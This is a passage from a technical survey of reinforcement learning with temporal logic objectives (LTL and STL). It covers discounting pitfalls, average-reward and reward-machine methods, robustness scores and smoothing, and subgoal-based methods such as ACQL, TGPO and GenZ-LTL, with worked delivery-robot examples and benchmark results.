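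Removing the discount on waiting can also leave the robot waiting forever. Under eventual discounting, waiting one step and then taking the long route has a value of 0.90, the same as leaving at once. A robot that always breaks this tie in favour of waiting never leaves, so its true satisfaction probability is 0. Hahn and colleagues noticed this kind of tie in 2018, and their software chooses at random among all the actions that look best. The two-factor scheme breaks the tie in favour of leaving, because each step of waiting slightly reduces the value.

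### Why no discounted reward is exact

All of these methods need a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Alur and colleagues proved that an ordinary discounted reward cannot avoid this dependence, even for a formula as simple as "F goal". For some sets of states and actions, any reward and discount factor fixed in advance will fail for some transition probabilities, meaning that an optimal policy for the reward is suboptimal for the formula. This holds even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

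The proof uses an agent with two options. The direct option reaches the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise fails permanently. The waiting option puts the agent in a state where, at each step, it stays with probability p₃ and otherwise moves to the goal. If p₁ and p₃ are both 1, the direct option always succeeds and the waiting option never does, so a correct reward must give the direct option a higher value by some margin. If both probabilities are very slightly below 1, the waiting option eventually succeeds with probability 1 while the direct option can fail, so waiting becomes the correct choice. But the wait is so long that almost all of the discounted sum accumulates before it ends, and the direct option still has the higher value.

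For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward at the goal is 1. The direct option, which takes one step and succeeds 95% of the time, is worth about 0.94. Waiting always succeeds in the end, but it is worth only about 0.09 if the agent leaves the waiting state with probability 0.001 per step.

This theorem doesn't apply to the random-ending method because the method changes the environment by adding t. Alur and colleagues left open whether some such change could work without a parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. They proved that no translation to discounted reward is robust, even if it changes the environment, provided that each step in the changed environment uses at most one step of the original. "Robust" here means that policies close enough to optimal for the reward are always close to optimal for the formula.

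The reason is that satisfaction probabilities can jump. A robot that stands on a ledge and never slips satisfies "G not crash" with probability 1. If it slips with probability one in a million at each step, it will eventually crash, and the satisfaction probability is 0. Its discounted reward for staying safe, at γ = 0.99, falls only from 1 to 0.9999. (The same jump rules out a PAC guarantee for safety formulas in general.)

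### Average reward

Discounting causes these problems because it gives early steps the most weight. Under long-run average reward, no finite stretch of steps affects the result. Alur and colleagues show that average reward gives an exact translation for pure reachability and pure safety formulas. For reachability, the agent earns 1 per step once it has reached the goal. For safety, it earns 1 per step as long as nothing bad has happened. The delivery robot can likewise earn 1 per step in "done". The long route then averages 0.90 and the dangerous short route 0.85, because 20 steps of travel don't affect the long-run average.

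Recurrence formulas are harder because an average reward depends on how often an event occurs. A run that visits the office once every million steps satisfies "G F office", and so does a run that never leaves the office. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels can handle this formula in every environment.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, gets around this with a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. Their example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once shows why memory is essential. Any memoryless reward gives the same long-run average to a car that never visits and a car that visits once and then drives around forever.

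Suppose first that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Software can then find small accepting end components of the product in which each state has one prescribed action. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in such a component. If the agent deviates from the prescribed action there, it receives no reward from then on. A policy that settles into one of these components has a long-run average reward of 1 per step, no matter how often it takes accepting transitions.

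If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also records every transition seen so far and works out the components from that record. A component that looks closed may have an undiscovered exit, so when the agent discovers a new transition, the machine updates its record and gives the agent another chance to earn rewards. This works for every LTL formula, but the record makes the machine exponentially large. When the possible transitions are known, the machine is about the size of the automaton.

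Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns an optimal policy by solving a sequence of discounted problems. Round k uses γ = 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and after some point every successful round gives an optimal policy. This settled whether an agent can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit. However, the algorithm does not indicate when it has found an optimal policy, and the proof covers only finite environments that the agent observes fully.

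Kazemi and colleagues have a more practical method for a narrower class of problems. The environment must be "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The formula must be an "absolute liveness" property, meaning a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of events is added to the start. "F goal" and "G F office" both qualify. Under these conditions the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to choose between more frequent success and more probable success.

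The reward is 1 for each accepting transition. The automaton may still get stuck after a wrong nondeterministic choice, even though the environment allows a fresh start. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that resets the automaton to its initial state and incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, an optimal policy resets only finitely often. The run then still satisfies an absolute liveness formula, because such a formula doesn't depend on what happened before the last reset.

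The comparison with the random-ending and two-factor methods used a setting where the agent learns from one uninterrupted run. Each method had 200 random parameter settings per example, with 10 million training steps for each setting. On many examples the older methods never succeeded, whereas on every example the average-reward method learned a policy with satisfaction probability 1 with some settings. The older methods do much better if the environment restarts regularly, as they were designed to expect. With restarts for the older methods only and hand-tuned parameters for all three, the new method was the fastest on three of ten benchmarks. It took 1 second on a 16-state grid, where the random-ending method took 20 and the two-factor method 10. On a 1,296-state grid it took 16 seconds and the others about 3.

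The delivery robot example meets neither condition, because the robot cannot recover from a crash and absolute liveness excludes every formula that a finite run can violate. The method therefore cannot handle the safety clauses that make the robot's task difficult.

### Optimal policies after a finite stage

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does not use a reward. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to maximise the probability of reaching a set of target states. In principle, the algorithm also covers LTL, with the accepting end components of the product as the target.

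A finite number of samples can't rule out a very rare transition. If the agent knew the smallest nonzero transition probability, it would know how long to sample. The algorithm instead guesses this probability and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. It runs simulations, updates its model, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching the target, and extracts a policy.

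At some stage, the guess falls below the true smallest transition probability, and the allowed error falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, any policy within the allowed error is optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. For the original delivery robot, with satisfaction probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the smallest transition probability and the gap are both 0.05, so the conditions hold from stage 5, where 1/2ᵏ is about 0.03.

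A user who doesn't know the gap must use a general lower bound, which is far more pessimistic. The paper's bound depends on the numbers of states and actions and on the denominators of the transition probabilities. For the robot's four states and three actions, it is roughly 10⁻⁴¹, which would put the stage at about 136.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested an implementation, with some practical adjustments, on nine standard benchmarks. The quality of the learned policy levelled off at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, "dining philosophers", the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found a good policy long before the bounds could show that it was good. At least one benchmark could not test policy quality, because the highest probability of reaching its target was 0, which made every policy optimal. The method also needs an explicit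 model of the environment, and the researchers call learning without one the critical next step towards practical use.

### When rewards are too rare

Under the A-B-C formula from the first section, the agent gets no reward until it has made all three visits in order. If it never completes them, it has no reward to learn from, even if the reward is correct.

An engineer could remedy this by using the automaton to track the agent's progress and giving a reward of 1/3 for each of the three visits, but that changes the task. Suppose one policy always visits A and B but can then never reach C, while another visits all three half the time and none of them otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the first earns an average of 2/3 and the second 1/2, although only the second ever completes the task.

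Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such hints without changing which policy is best. Each automaton state q gets a number Φ(q), its potential, and a transition from q to q′ earns the extra reward

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

Over an endless run with γ below 1, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(q₀), where q₀ is the initial automaton state, so their total is the same for every policy. For example, with a potential of 1/3 per completed visit and γ = 0.99, an agent stuck after visiting A and B loses about 0.007 at every step, and these losses eventually cancel the rewards it gained for those visits.

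The extra reward from potential-based shaping cancels out only if the episode runs to its end, however. If training cuts each episode off after 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its final potential. Under eventual discounting, the extra reward never shrinks while an agent is stuck in a non-accepting state, because the discount factor there is 1. An engineer who combines shaping with eventual discounting has to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

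The potentials can be learned rather than fixed in advance. Kazemi and colleagues mention a 2021 method that learns the value of each transition in a reward machine and uses those values to shape the reward during training. Their own method resets the automaton and applies the penalty as soon as it reaches a state from which no accepting transition is reachable, so the agent spends less time on attempts that cannot succeed. The early reset doesn't change which policies are optimal.

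Voloshin and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and have the agent learn more from each attempt. Because the automaton's rules are known, software can work out what a movement the agent really made would have done if the automaton had been in a different state. Suppose the agent wanders into C before it has found A. This achieves nothing in the real run, but the same movement completes the task in a copy of the run where A and B are already done, and the agent learns from the copy as well. The method improved learning in discrete and continuous environments. It can't help with places the agent has never visited, because it reuses only real movements.

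*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the agent's actions would change the outcome. The agent can then adjust its policy in the direction of improvement instead of waiting to succeed by chance. True-or-false labels hinder this, because moving a centimetre closer to the goal changes nothing until the robot crosses the boundary. The labels therefore have to change gradually near the boundary, so that a near miss scores better than a wide one.

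## Signal temporal logic: rewarding the margin of success

A true-or-false formula gives the same score to a robot that stops a centimetre short of its goal and one that never sets off. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas from statements about measurements, so software can also calculate by how much each statement holds or fails. Robustness combines these margins into one number for the whole formula, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. Many researchers have used this number directly as the reward.

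### Computing the margin

Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler introduced this measure in 2010. Its rules follow the structure of the formula. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, list them in roughly this form, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ from time t onwards:

- ρ(μ ≥ c, t) = μ(sₜ) − c
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
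- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b

"Until" combines a maximum and a minimum. Each time t′ in the interval is a candidate for the moment when ψ comes true. Its score is the lowest robustness among ψ at t′ and φ at every time up to t′. The robustness of "φ U[a,b] ψ" is the highest score of any candidate.

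Suppose the delivery robot has to come within 1 metre of the goal at some point in the next 5 seconds and stay at least 0.5 metres from every obstacle. If g is the distance to the goal and d the distance to the nearest obstacle, the formula is "F[1,5] (g ≤ 1) and G[1,5] (d ≥ 0.5)". The robot takes one reading per second.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal, g | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
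| Distance to obstacle, d | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Goal margin, 1 − g | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Obstacle margin, d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The "eventually" part takes the largest goal margin, 0.6, and the "always" part takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.2. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 0.2. If sensor errors shift every distance by less than 0.2 metres, the formula is still true. If the robot had passed the obstacle at 0.3 metres in second 3, the robustness would have been −0.2.

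### Giving the learner its history

At second 5 the robot is in the same place whether it passed the obstacle at a distance of 0.7 metres or 0.3 metres, but the score is 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. A reward that depends only on the current state therefore cannot reproduce the score.

The most direct remedy is to make the recent past part of the state. In 2016, Aksaray and colleagues gave the learner a window of past states long enough to evaluate the formula. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), point out that the number of states then grows exponentially with the time span of the formula. With 100 possible positions and a window of five steps, there are up to ten billion windows. In 2020, Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the window with flags that record which subformulas the run has satisfied so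 far. According to Meng and colleagues, both methods handle at most two layers of temporal operators, such as an "always" inside an "eventually".

Another compact form of memory stores running extremes. For the robot's formula, it needs to hold only the best goal margin so far, the worst obstacle margin so far and the time. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) automatically build monitors with registers for the minima and maxima that a formula requires. Their logic is a graded version of LTL on finite traces, with values from 0 to 1, and it lacks STL's time intervals.

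Another option is to score the whole episode after it ends. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) introduces "truncated" LTL for this purpose. Like STL, it has robustness, but its operators apply to the whole episode and don't need time bounds. A designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge may have no deadline in mind for opening the door, and a badly chosen deadline could make the task impossible for the hardware.

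A simulated three-jointed arm learned two tasks from this score. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance reward worked about as well. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness reward did considerably better than the distance reward, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward made of fixed bonuses and penalties. The researchers judged all the policies by robustness, which favours agents trained on it, although a positive value means the arm completed the task.

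Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected that a single score at the end influences every state in the episode equally, so the learner can't tell which moments were good. They scored short windows instead. In cart-pole, the agent usually gets a reward for every step in which the pole is roughly upright and the cart is on the track. An agent can exploit this by drifting slowly sideways, because the episode ends before the cart runs off the track. Their formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees, and the cart to stay within 0.5 units and repeatedly slow almost to a stop. With windows of 15 steps, the agent learned to balance for longer early in training. However, nothing outside a window affects its score, so the score can differ from the robustness of the whole run.

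For an unfinished run, software can compute an interval that is certain to contain the final robustness. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use such intervals during training in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. After second 3 in the table, the best goal margin so far is −1.0, and it could still rise to 1.0, since a distance can't be negative. The worst obstacle margin is 0.2, and it could still fall to −0.5. The final robustness must therefore lie between −1.0 and 0.2. After second 4 the interval is −0.5 to 0.2, and after second 5 it shrinks to the single value 0.2. If the robot had passed the obstacle at 0.3 metres, the upper end would have dropped to −0.2 in second 3, making the violation certain. For a formula that spans a whole episode, the interval may stay wide almost until the end, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues prefer formulas with short horizons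 to guide training.

### Where the margin misleads

Even with a perfect memory, the agent can learn the wrong thing from robustness. One reason is that robustness takes the minimum of the margins, so only the worst one affects the score. Suppose an untrained robot never gets closer than 3 metres to the goal, which gives a goal margin of −2. The run scores −2 whether the robot keeps well away from the obstacle or drives straight into it, because hitting the obstacle gives a margin of −0.5, which is still above −2. The reward gives the robot no reason to avoid the obstacle until it has learned to get within 1.5 metres of the goal. The problem gets worse with more clauses. A robot that has to visit A, B and C gets no credit for reaching A and B if C was the farthest away all along.

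The minimum also compares margins in different units as if the units were the same. Li and colleagues had this problem when they taught a real two-armed robot, Baxter, to put bread in a toaster. They rescaled the gripper's margins to match the rest, because the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 while the other conditions concerned positions in space.

Rescaling can't change whether a formula is true, but it can change which policy scores highest. Suppose a formula requires a robot to avoid an obstacle and stay under a speed limit, so its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. One run clears the obstacle by 0.2 metres and stays 0.3 metres per second under the limit, so it scores 0.2. A second run clears the obstacle by only 0.01 metres but stays 0.5 metres per second under the limit, so it scores 0.01. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres but leaves speed in metres per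 second, the scores become 0.3 and 0.5. The second run now scores higher, because the distance to the obstacle hardly affects the result. The choice of units therefore acts as a set of weights, which formulas were supposed to make unnecessary.

In a random environment, a policy with higher average robustness can be less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy always has a robustness of 0.1, so it satisfies the formula every time. Another has a robustness of 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Its average is 0.6, but it fails a fifth of the time. An agent that maximises average robustness picks the second policy.

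The delivery robot's choice can also depend on where it fails. Suppose the robot has a deadline that both routes meet, and a successful run has a robustness of 0.2 on the narrow short route and 0.6 on the wider long route. A crash on the short route happens near the goal and scores −0.5, so that route averages 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17. If the robot gets stuck 1 metre outside the goal area when it fails on the long route, that route averages 0.90 × 0.6 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.44, and the robot takes it. If it gets stuck 4 metres outside, the average falls to 0.14 and the robot takes the short route. The choice changes even though the probability of satisfying the specification stays at 0.95 on the short route and 0.90 on the long one.

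This gap doesn't arise if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, because the best run then has positive robustness whenever any run does. For random environments, Bozkurt and colleagues, in their paper on reward machines for STL, reject average robustness as an objective because of this gap. They still report it next to the satisfaction rate, counting negative scores as zero. On that measure the risky policy above would average 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the satisfaction rate is the safer figure to compare.

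### What smoothing costs

Minima and maxima also cause trouble for learning methods that follow a gradient. A small change in the trajectory affects the score only if it changes the one moment and the one clause that currently determine it. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use smooth approximations instead:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

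min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(exp(−βx₁) + … + exp(−βxₙ))

Every value now has some influence, and those closest to the extreme have the most. This also reduces the masking, because progress on a clause other than the worst one raises the score a little. A larger β brings the approximation closer to the true value but makes the function less smooth.

With smoothing, a positive score no longer proves that the run satisfied the formula, because the smooth maximum of n values can exceed the true maximum by up to log(n)/β. Li and colleagues used episodes of 200 steps and, for some of their results, β = 9, which allows an error of log(200)/9 ≈ 0.59 for a single "eventually". A robot that spends all 200 steps half a metre outside the goal would have a true robustness of −0.5 but a smoothed score of about 0.09. Reducing the maximum error to 0.05 would require a β of about 106. The smooth minimum can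 be too low, so it can make a successful run look like a failure but not the reverse.

Smoothing can change which trajectories are best at every finite β, although the paper also claims that above some finite β they stay the same. For example, the minimum of x and 1 − 2x is highest at x = 1/3, but its smooth version is highest at 1/3 − log(2)/(3β), which approaches 1/3 as β grows but never reaches it. In practice the difference may be small, and a designer can check finished runs with the unsmoothed robustness, as Li and colleagues did in their comparisons. When a simulated car had to visit three goals in order and avoid an obstacle, their method learned faster and found better policies than one that used the unsmoothed robustness. On a task with a single goal, the two methods were about equal.

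### Automata with clocks

In the LTL methods of the previous sections, an automaton supplies both the memory and the reward. For STL, the automaton also has to measure time. For the rule "after every visit to A, return to the centre within 30 steps", it has to track how long ago each visit was. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Bozkurt and colleagues, does this with an alternating automaton that has a clock. Each new visit starts a branch with its own clock at zero, and every branch has to succeed. The list of branches and clock readings becomes part of the agent's state.

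The method reintroduces the margin as a probability. It treats each measurement as slightly noisy, so a reading near a threshold partly satisfies the condition and leaves the automaton partly in one state and partly in another. The reward at each step is proportional to the share in accepting states. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

A return below 1 is harder to interpret. At an "and", the method divides the probability equally between the branches and adds up their rewards. A policy that always meets one of two requirements but never the other can therefore earn about 0.5 without ever satisfying the formula, while a policy that meets both 40% of the time, and neither otherwise, earns about 0.4.

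In principle, the construction covers all of STL, including nested operators and formulas without deadlines, as long as it is enough to check the signal only when the agent observes it. The implementation keeps at most 50 branches in the list and treats any new branch as a failure once the list is full.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. In each case, a single horizontal position x had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target region. The baselines received robustness as their reward and used either a stack of 5, 50 or 500 past observations or a recurrent neural network as memory.

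On the easier task, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines in every environment except one of the arms, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the optimum. It isn't clear how much of this gap is due to the better memory and how much to the different reward, because no baseline combined the automaton's memory with a robustness reward. A version of the new method with ordinary true-or-false thresholds satisfied the formula about as often as the full method, but usually with smaller margins.

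Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write a reward machine by hand and use STL formulas as the conditions for its transitions. Any STL formula can serve as a condition, though short ones work best, and no theorem connects the total reward to a formula for the whole task. In a grid world where an agent had to pick up a key and open a door, they compared their method with the same learning algorithm trained on the environment's own reward, with five runs each. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. On a 7 × 7 grid there was no difference, but on the smallest grid, 6 × 6, the average was 0.95 with the machine and 0.18 without it, so grid size alone doesn't explain the results.

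Their cart-pole task shows a use of STL and an old weakness of hand-written rewards. The cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step and never crossed to B. The researchers then added a formula that describes this behaviour, "at some time between steps 100 and 200, the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on the left", and ended the episode whenever the formula became true. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the earlier ones had stayed near 800.

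### Fixing the timetable

Much of the difficulty comes from choices that a formula leaves open, such as when to visit a place or which side of an "or" to satisfy. If something else makes these choices first, the agent has a simpler problem. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, make them before training with a spatiotemporal tube. This is a region that moves and changes shape over time, built so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at time t is

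k × (radius at time t − distance from the centre at time t),

where k is a positive constant. The agent needs only its current state and the time, because the tube already accounts for the history.

The method covers all of STL over a finite horizon, provided someone can build a tube for the formula. But the tube is only one way to satisfy the formula. If the robot's motors are too weak to follow it, the agent can't succeed, even if it could have followed a different tube.

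Box-shaped tubes have a second weakness. Their reward adds up the margins in each dimension, so a positive margin in one can offset a negative margin in another. With equal weights, a state that is 0.1 outside the tube in one dimension and 0.2 inside it in another still earns a positive reward. The sum avoids the masking that a minimum causes, but a positive reward no longer shows that the robot is inside the tube.

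Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft. Building the tubes took about a minute at most, and training took an hour for the wheeled robot and about 15 minutes for each of the others. In the spacecraft test, the learned controller kept within the actuators' limits, which an earlier tube controller had exceeded. The researchers show example trajectories but no success rates. The cart-pole briefly left its box-shaped tube between seconds 10 and 12. The researchers describe the controller's recovery as an advantage over methods that break down at the boundary, but acknowledge that such an exit could mean a collision and that the method gives no hard safety guarantee.

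TGPO, a method from Meng and colleagues, instead searches for a good timetable during training. For "reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps", it might pick step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The task becomes a sequence of subgoals with set times, plus constraints such as "avoid C throughout". The agent's state includes the time, the number of subgoals completed and a flag for each constraint. The agent earns rewards for getting closer to the current subgoal, completing subgoals and finishing the whole task, and penalties for violating constraints. The reward at the last step also includes robustness.

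TGPO chooses the times using the critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will earn from a given start and timetable. A random search changes one time at a time, keeping every change that raises the critic's estimate and some that lower it, so it mostly tries promising timetables. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach two places in either order, the critic's estimates were high for two separate groups of timetables, one for each order.

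Meng and colleagues compared TGPO with five other methods in five simulated environments, using ten formulas in each and seven training runs per formula. The other methods included ones that used stacked states, subformula flags and a recurrent network. Each of them had ten attempts from every starting point and kept the one with the highest robustness, whereas TGPO had only one attempt.

| Environment | TGPO success rate | Baselines |
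|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | 87.53% | best: 84.11% (stacked states) |
| Quadrotor drone | 86.46% | most below 10% |
| Four-legged robot | 61.57% | most below 10% |

Stacking past states did almost as well as TGPO on the easiest system, where episodes lasted 100 steps. As the researchers lengthened the episodes to as many as 1,000 steps, the success rate of stacking fell sharply, while TGPO's stayed high.

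Further tests on the moving point separated the effects of reward and memory. With TGPO's full memory but only robustness as the reward, the success rate was 11.73%. A penalty for violated constraints raised it to 46.85%, and a reward for getting closer to the next subgoal raised it to 84.59%. With that reward, removing the progress records from the state cut the rate to 47.51%, and removing the time as well cut it to 11.43%. A learner evidently needs both frequent feedback and a memory. The low success rate with robustness alone doesn't show how much harm the minimum does, because that reward also came only once, at the end of the episode.

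TGPO handles "and", "until" and deeply nested temporal operators, but not "or" or "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five times to choose. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Its reward depends on weights that the researchers set by hand: 20 for completing a subgoal, 20 for finishing the task, and a penalty of 1.5 to 3.5, depending on the environment, for violating constraints. These weights influence how much risk the agent takes to satisfy the formula.

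## Learning long tasks in stages

TGPO, described in the previous section, splits a long task into subgoals with set times. An LTL automaton already contains similar subgoals, because each of its states marks a stage of the task. An agent that learns stage by stage gets feedback more often than one rewarded only for finishing the whole task.

### From edges to subgoals

The A-B-C formula requires the agent to visit A, then B, then C, and to avoid D throughout. At the start, the label A moves the automaton to its next state and the label D moves it to the trap, so the first stage is "reach A, avoid D". The later stages are "reach B, avoid D" and "reach C, avoid D". In general, software derives each stage from the edges that leave the current automaton state. The agent should reach the label on an edge to a new state from which the automaton can still accept, and avoid the label on an edge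 to a state from which it can't. The delivery robot has only one stage before delivery, "reach goal, avoid crash".

The regions an agent must avoid can change during a task. Under "(not D) U (A and X F B)", the agent must stay out of D until it has visited A, but it may then cross D on its way to B.

An engineer can train a separate policy for each subgoal and add a higher-level rule that decides which one to run, as in the Logical Options Framework (2021). The alternative is to train a single goal-conditioned policy, which receives the current goal as an input, so that practice in reaching A also helps with reaching B. A goal-conditioned policy can also learn from failures through hindsight experience replay. If a robot sets out for A and ends up somewhere else, the learning algorithm changes the goal in the stored run to the place the robot reached and counts the run as a success.

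### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines a goal-conditioned policy with a separate estimate of safety. It first translates the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle "eventually always". The paper's worked example, "(not u) U ((g₁ or g₂) and X F g₃)", requires the agent to reach g₁ or g₂ without entering the unsafe region u, then reach g₃.

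Software finds every automaton state that cannot reach an accepting state. Here, the trap is the only such state. The software negates the conditions on the edges into these states to get the safety condition for each stage, and it gets the subgoals from the remaining edges.

| Stage | Subgoals | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | g₁ or g₂ | not u |
| After g₁ or g₂ | g₃ | none |
| Accepting state | g₃ (stay there) | none |

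The agent observes the environment state, the automaton state and the current subgoals, and learns two functions. The goal value estimates the reward that will follow an action, with a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state. The safety value estimates the worst safety margin that will occur after the action. At each step, the margin is the robustness of the current stage's safety condition, so entering u makes the margin negative in the first stage but doesn't affect it in later stages. The agent takes the action with the highest goal value among those with a safety value above 0. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest safety value.

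The learning target for the safety value is

γ_c × min(c, Q′) + (1 − γ_c) × c,

where c is the current margin, Q′ is the safety value at the next step and γ_c is a discount factor. With γ_c = 1, the target is simply the smaller of the current margin and the worst one to come. Learning is more stable with a lower factor, so γ_c starts at 0.80 and rises during training, up to a cap of 0.98. The cap limits how far ahead the agent can see danger. If the margin is 1 until a certain violation with margin −1, the safety value is negative only when the violation is at most 34 steps away. This is enough for a robot that can still turn round at that distance, but not for one that has already passed the last exit.

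Earlier methods put safety into the reward by ending the run at a violation or subtracting a penalty. The agent then trades violations against progress at a rate that depends on the size of the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning usually separately limits the expected sum of future costs, but long sums are hard to predict and someone has to choose the limit. For a condition such as "never enter u", ACQL only has to learn whether the worst margin is negative, so a threshold of 0 works for every task.

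However, the safety value is still an average over possible futures. In the previous section's example, the delivery robot's short route had an average robustness of about 0.17 despite a 5% risk of a crash. If the route's worst safety margin has the same average, ACQL would allow it because 0.17 is above 0, even though the long route never crashes. Manganaris and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to their optimal values in finite environments, and conclude that the final policy never violates the safety condition if violations can be avoided. This conclusion holds in deterministic environments, but the delivery robot is a counterexample when outcomes are random.

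In the experiments, a simulated point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot each learned five tasks. The obstacles existed only in the formula, so nothing physically stopped a robot from entering them. One baseline was the Logical Options Framework, with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step. The other was a reward machine, which used shaped rewards and ended the run at a violation. The table gives success rates averaged over the three robots.

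| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in a fixed order | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal, permanent obstacle | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Two goals, obstacle until the first | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Endless loop between two goals, permanent obstacle | 74% | 0% | 0% |

Logical options did about as well as ACQL on tasks without obstacles, but worse on tasks with them. The researchers took the penalty from the framework's original implementation, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. ACQL's results could also vary widely between training runs. On the fourth task, the point robot's average success rate was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five runs. These figures would result from three runs that always succeeded and two that never did.

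Removing hindsight replay, one of the method's two main components, lowered the success rate on the four tasks that end from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the other, a limit on the worst margin, with a limit on summed costs lowered success on the tasks with obstacles from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four limits. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then ran it on a real arm but give no success rate for that test.

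### One policy for many formulas

ACQL must be retrained for every new formula. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which trains a single policy that can follow unseen formulas. It trains on random subgoals of the form "reach this, avoid those", never on complete formulas. Given a formula, it builds the Büchi automaton, searches for paths to an accepting cycle, and lists the subgoals that would take the agent one edge further. It pursues the subgoal with the best combination of goal value and safety value, then repeats the process at the next automaton state.

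As in ACQL, the safety value measures the worst future violation, and safety is a constraint separate from the reward. A learned weight that varies by state determines how strongly the constraint counts during training.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the agent's observations. In ZoneEnv, a standard test environment, a robot drives among coloured zones and receives a ring of distance readings for each colour. For the current subgoal, software reduces these to one ring for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid. The policy therefore never has to learn what "green" means. However, an engineer has to design the reduction, and it works only if the sensor readings can be cleanly separated by label.

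On complex finite-horizon formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% to 99% of runs on average and violated the formula in at most about 1%. The strongest baselines succeeded in 82% to 94%.

### Results on two benchmarks

The same team then built a benchmark with 19 environment variants. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare GenZ-LTL with four other methods. The benchmark measures how often an agent satisfies a formula, how often it violates one and how many steps it takes. The table shows results in ZoneEnv. "Familiar" formulas resemble those the other methods trained on, while "new" ones have longer or different structures. The last column covers endless tasks in which the agent must keep returning to two zones while avoiding two others.

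| Method | What the policy receives | Success, familiar | Success, new | Violations, endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal | 98% | 96% | 4% |
| DeepLTL | sequence of subgoals | 84% | 71% | 34% |
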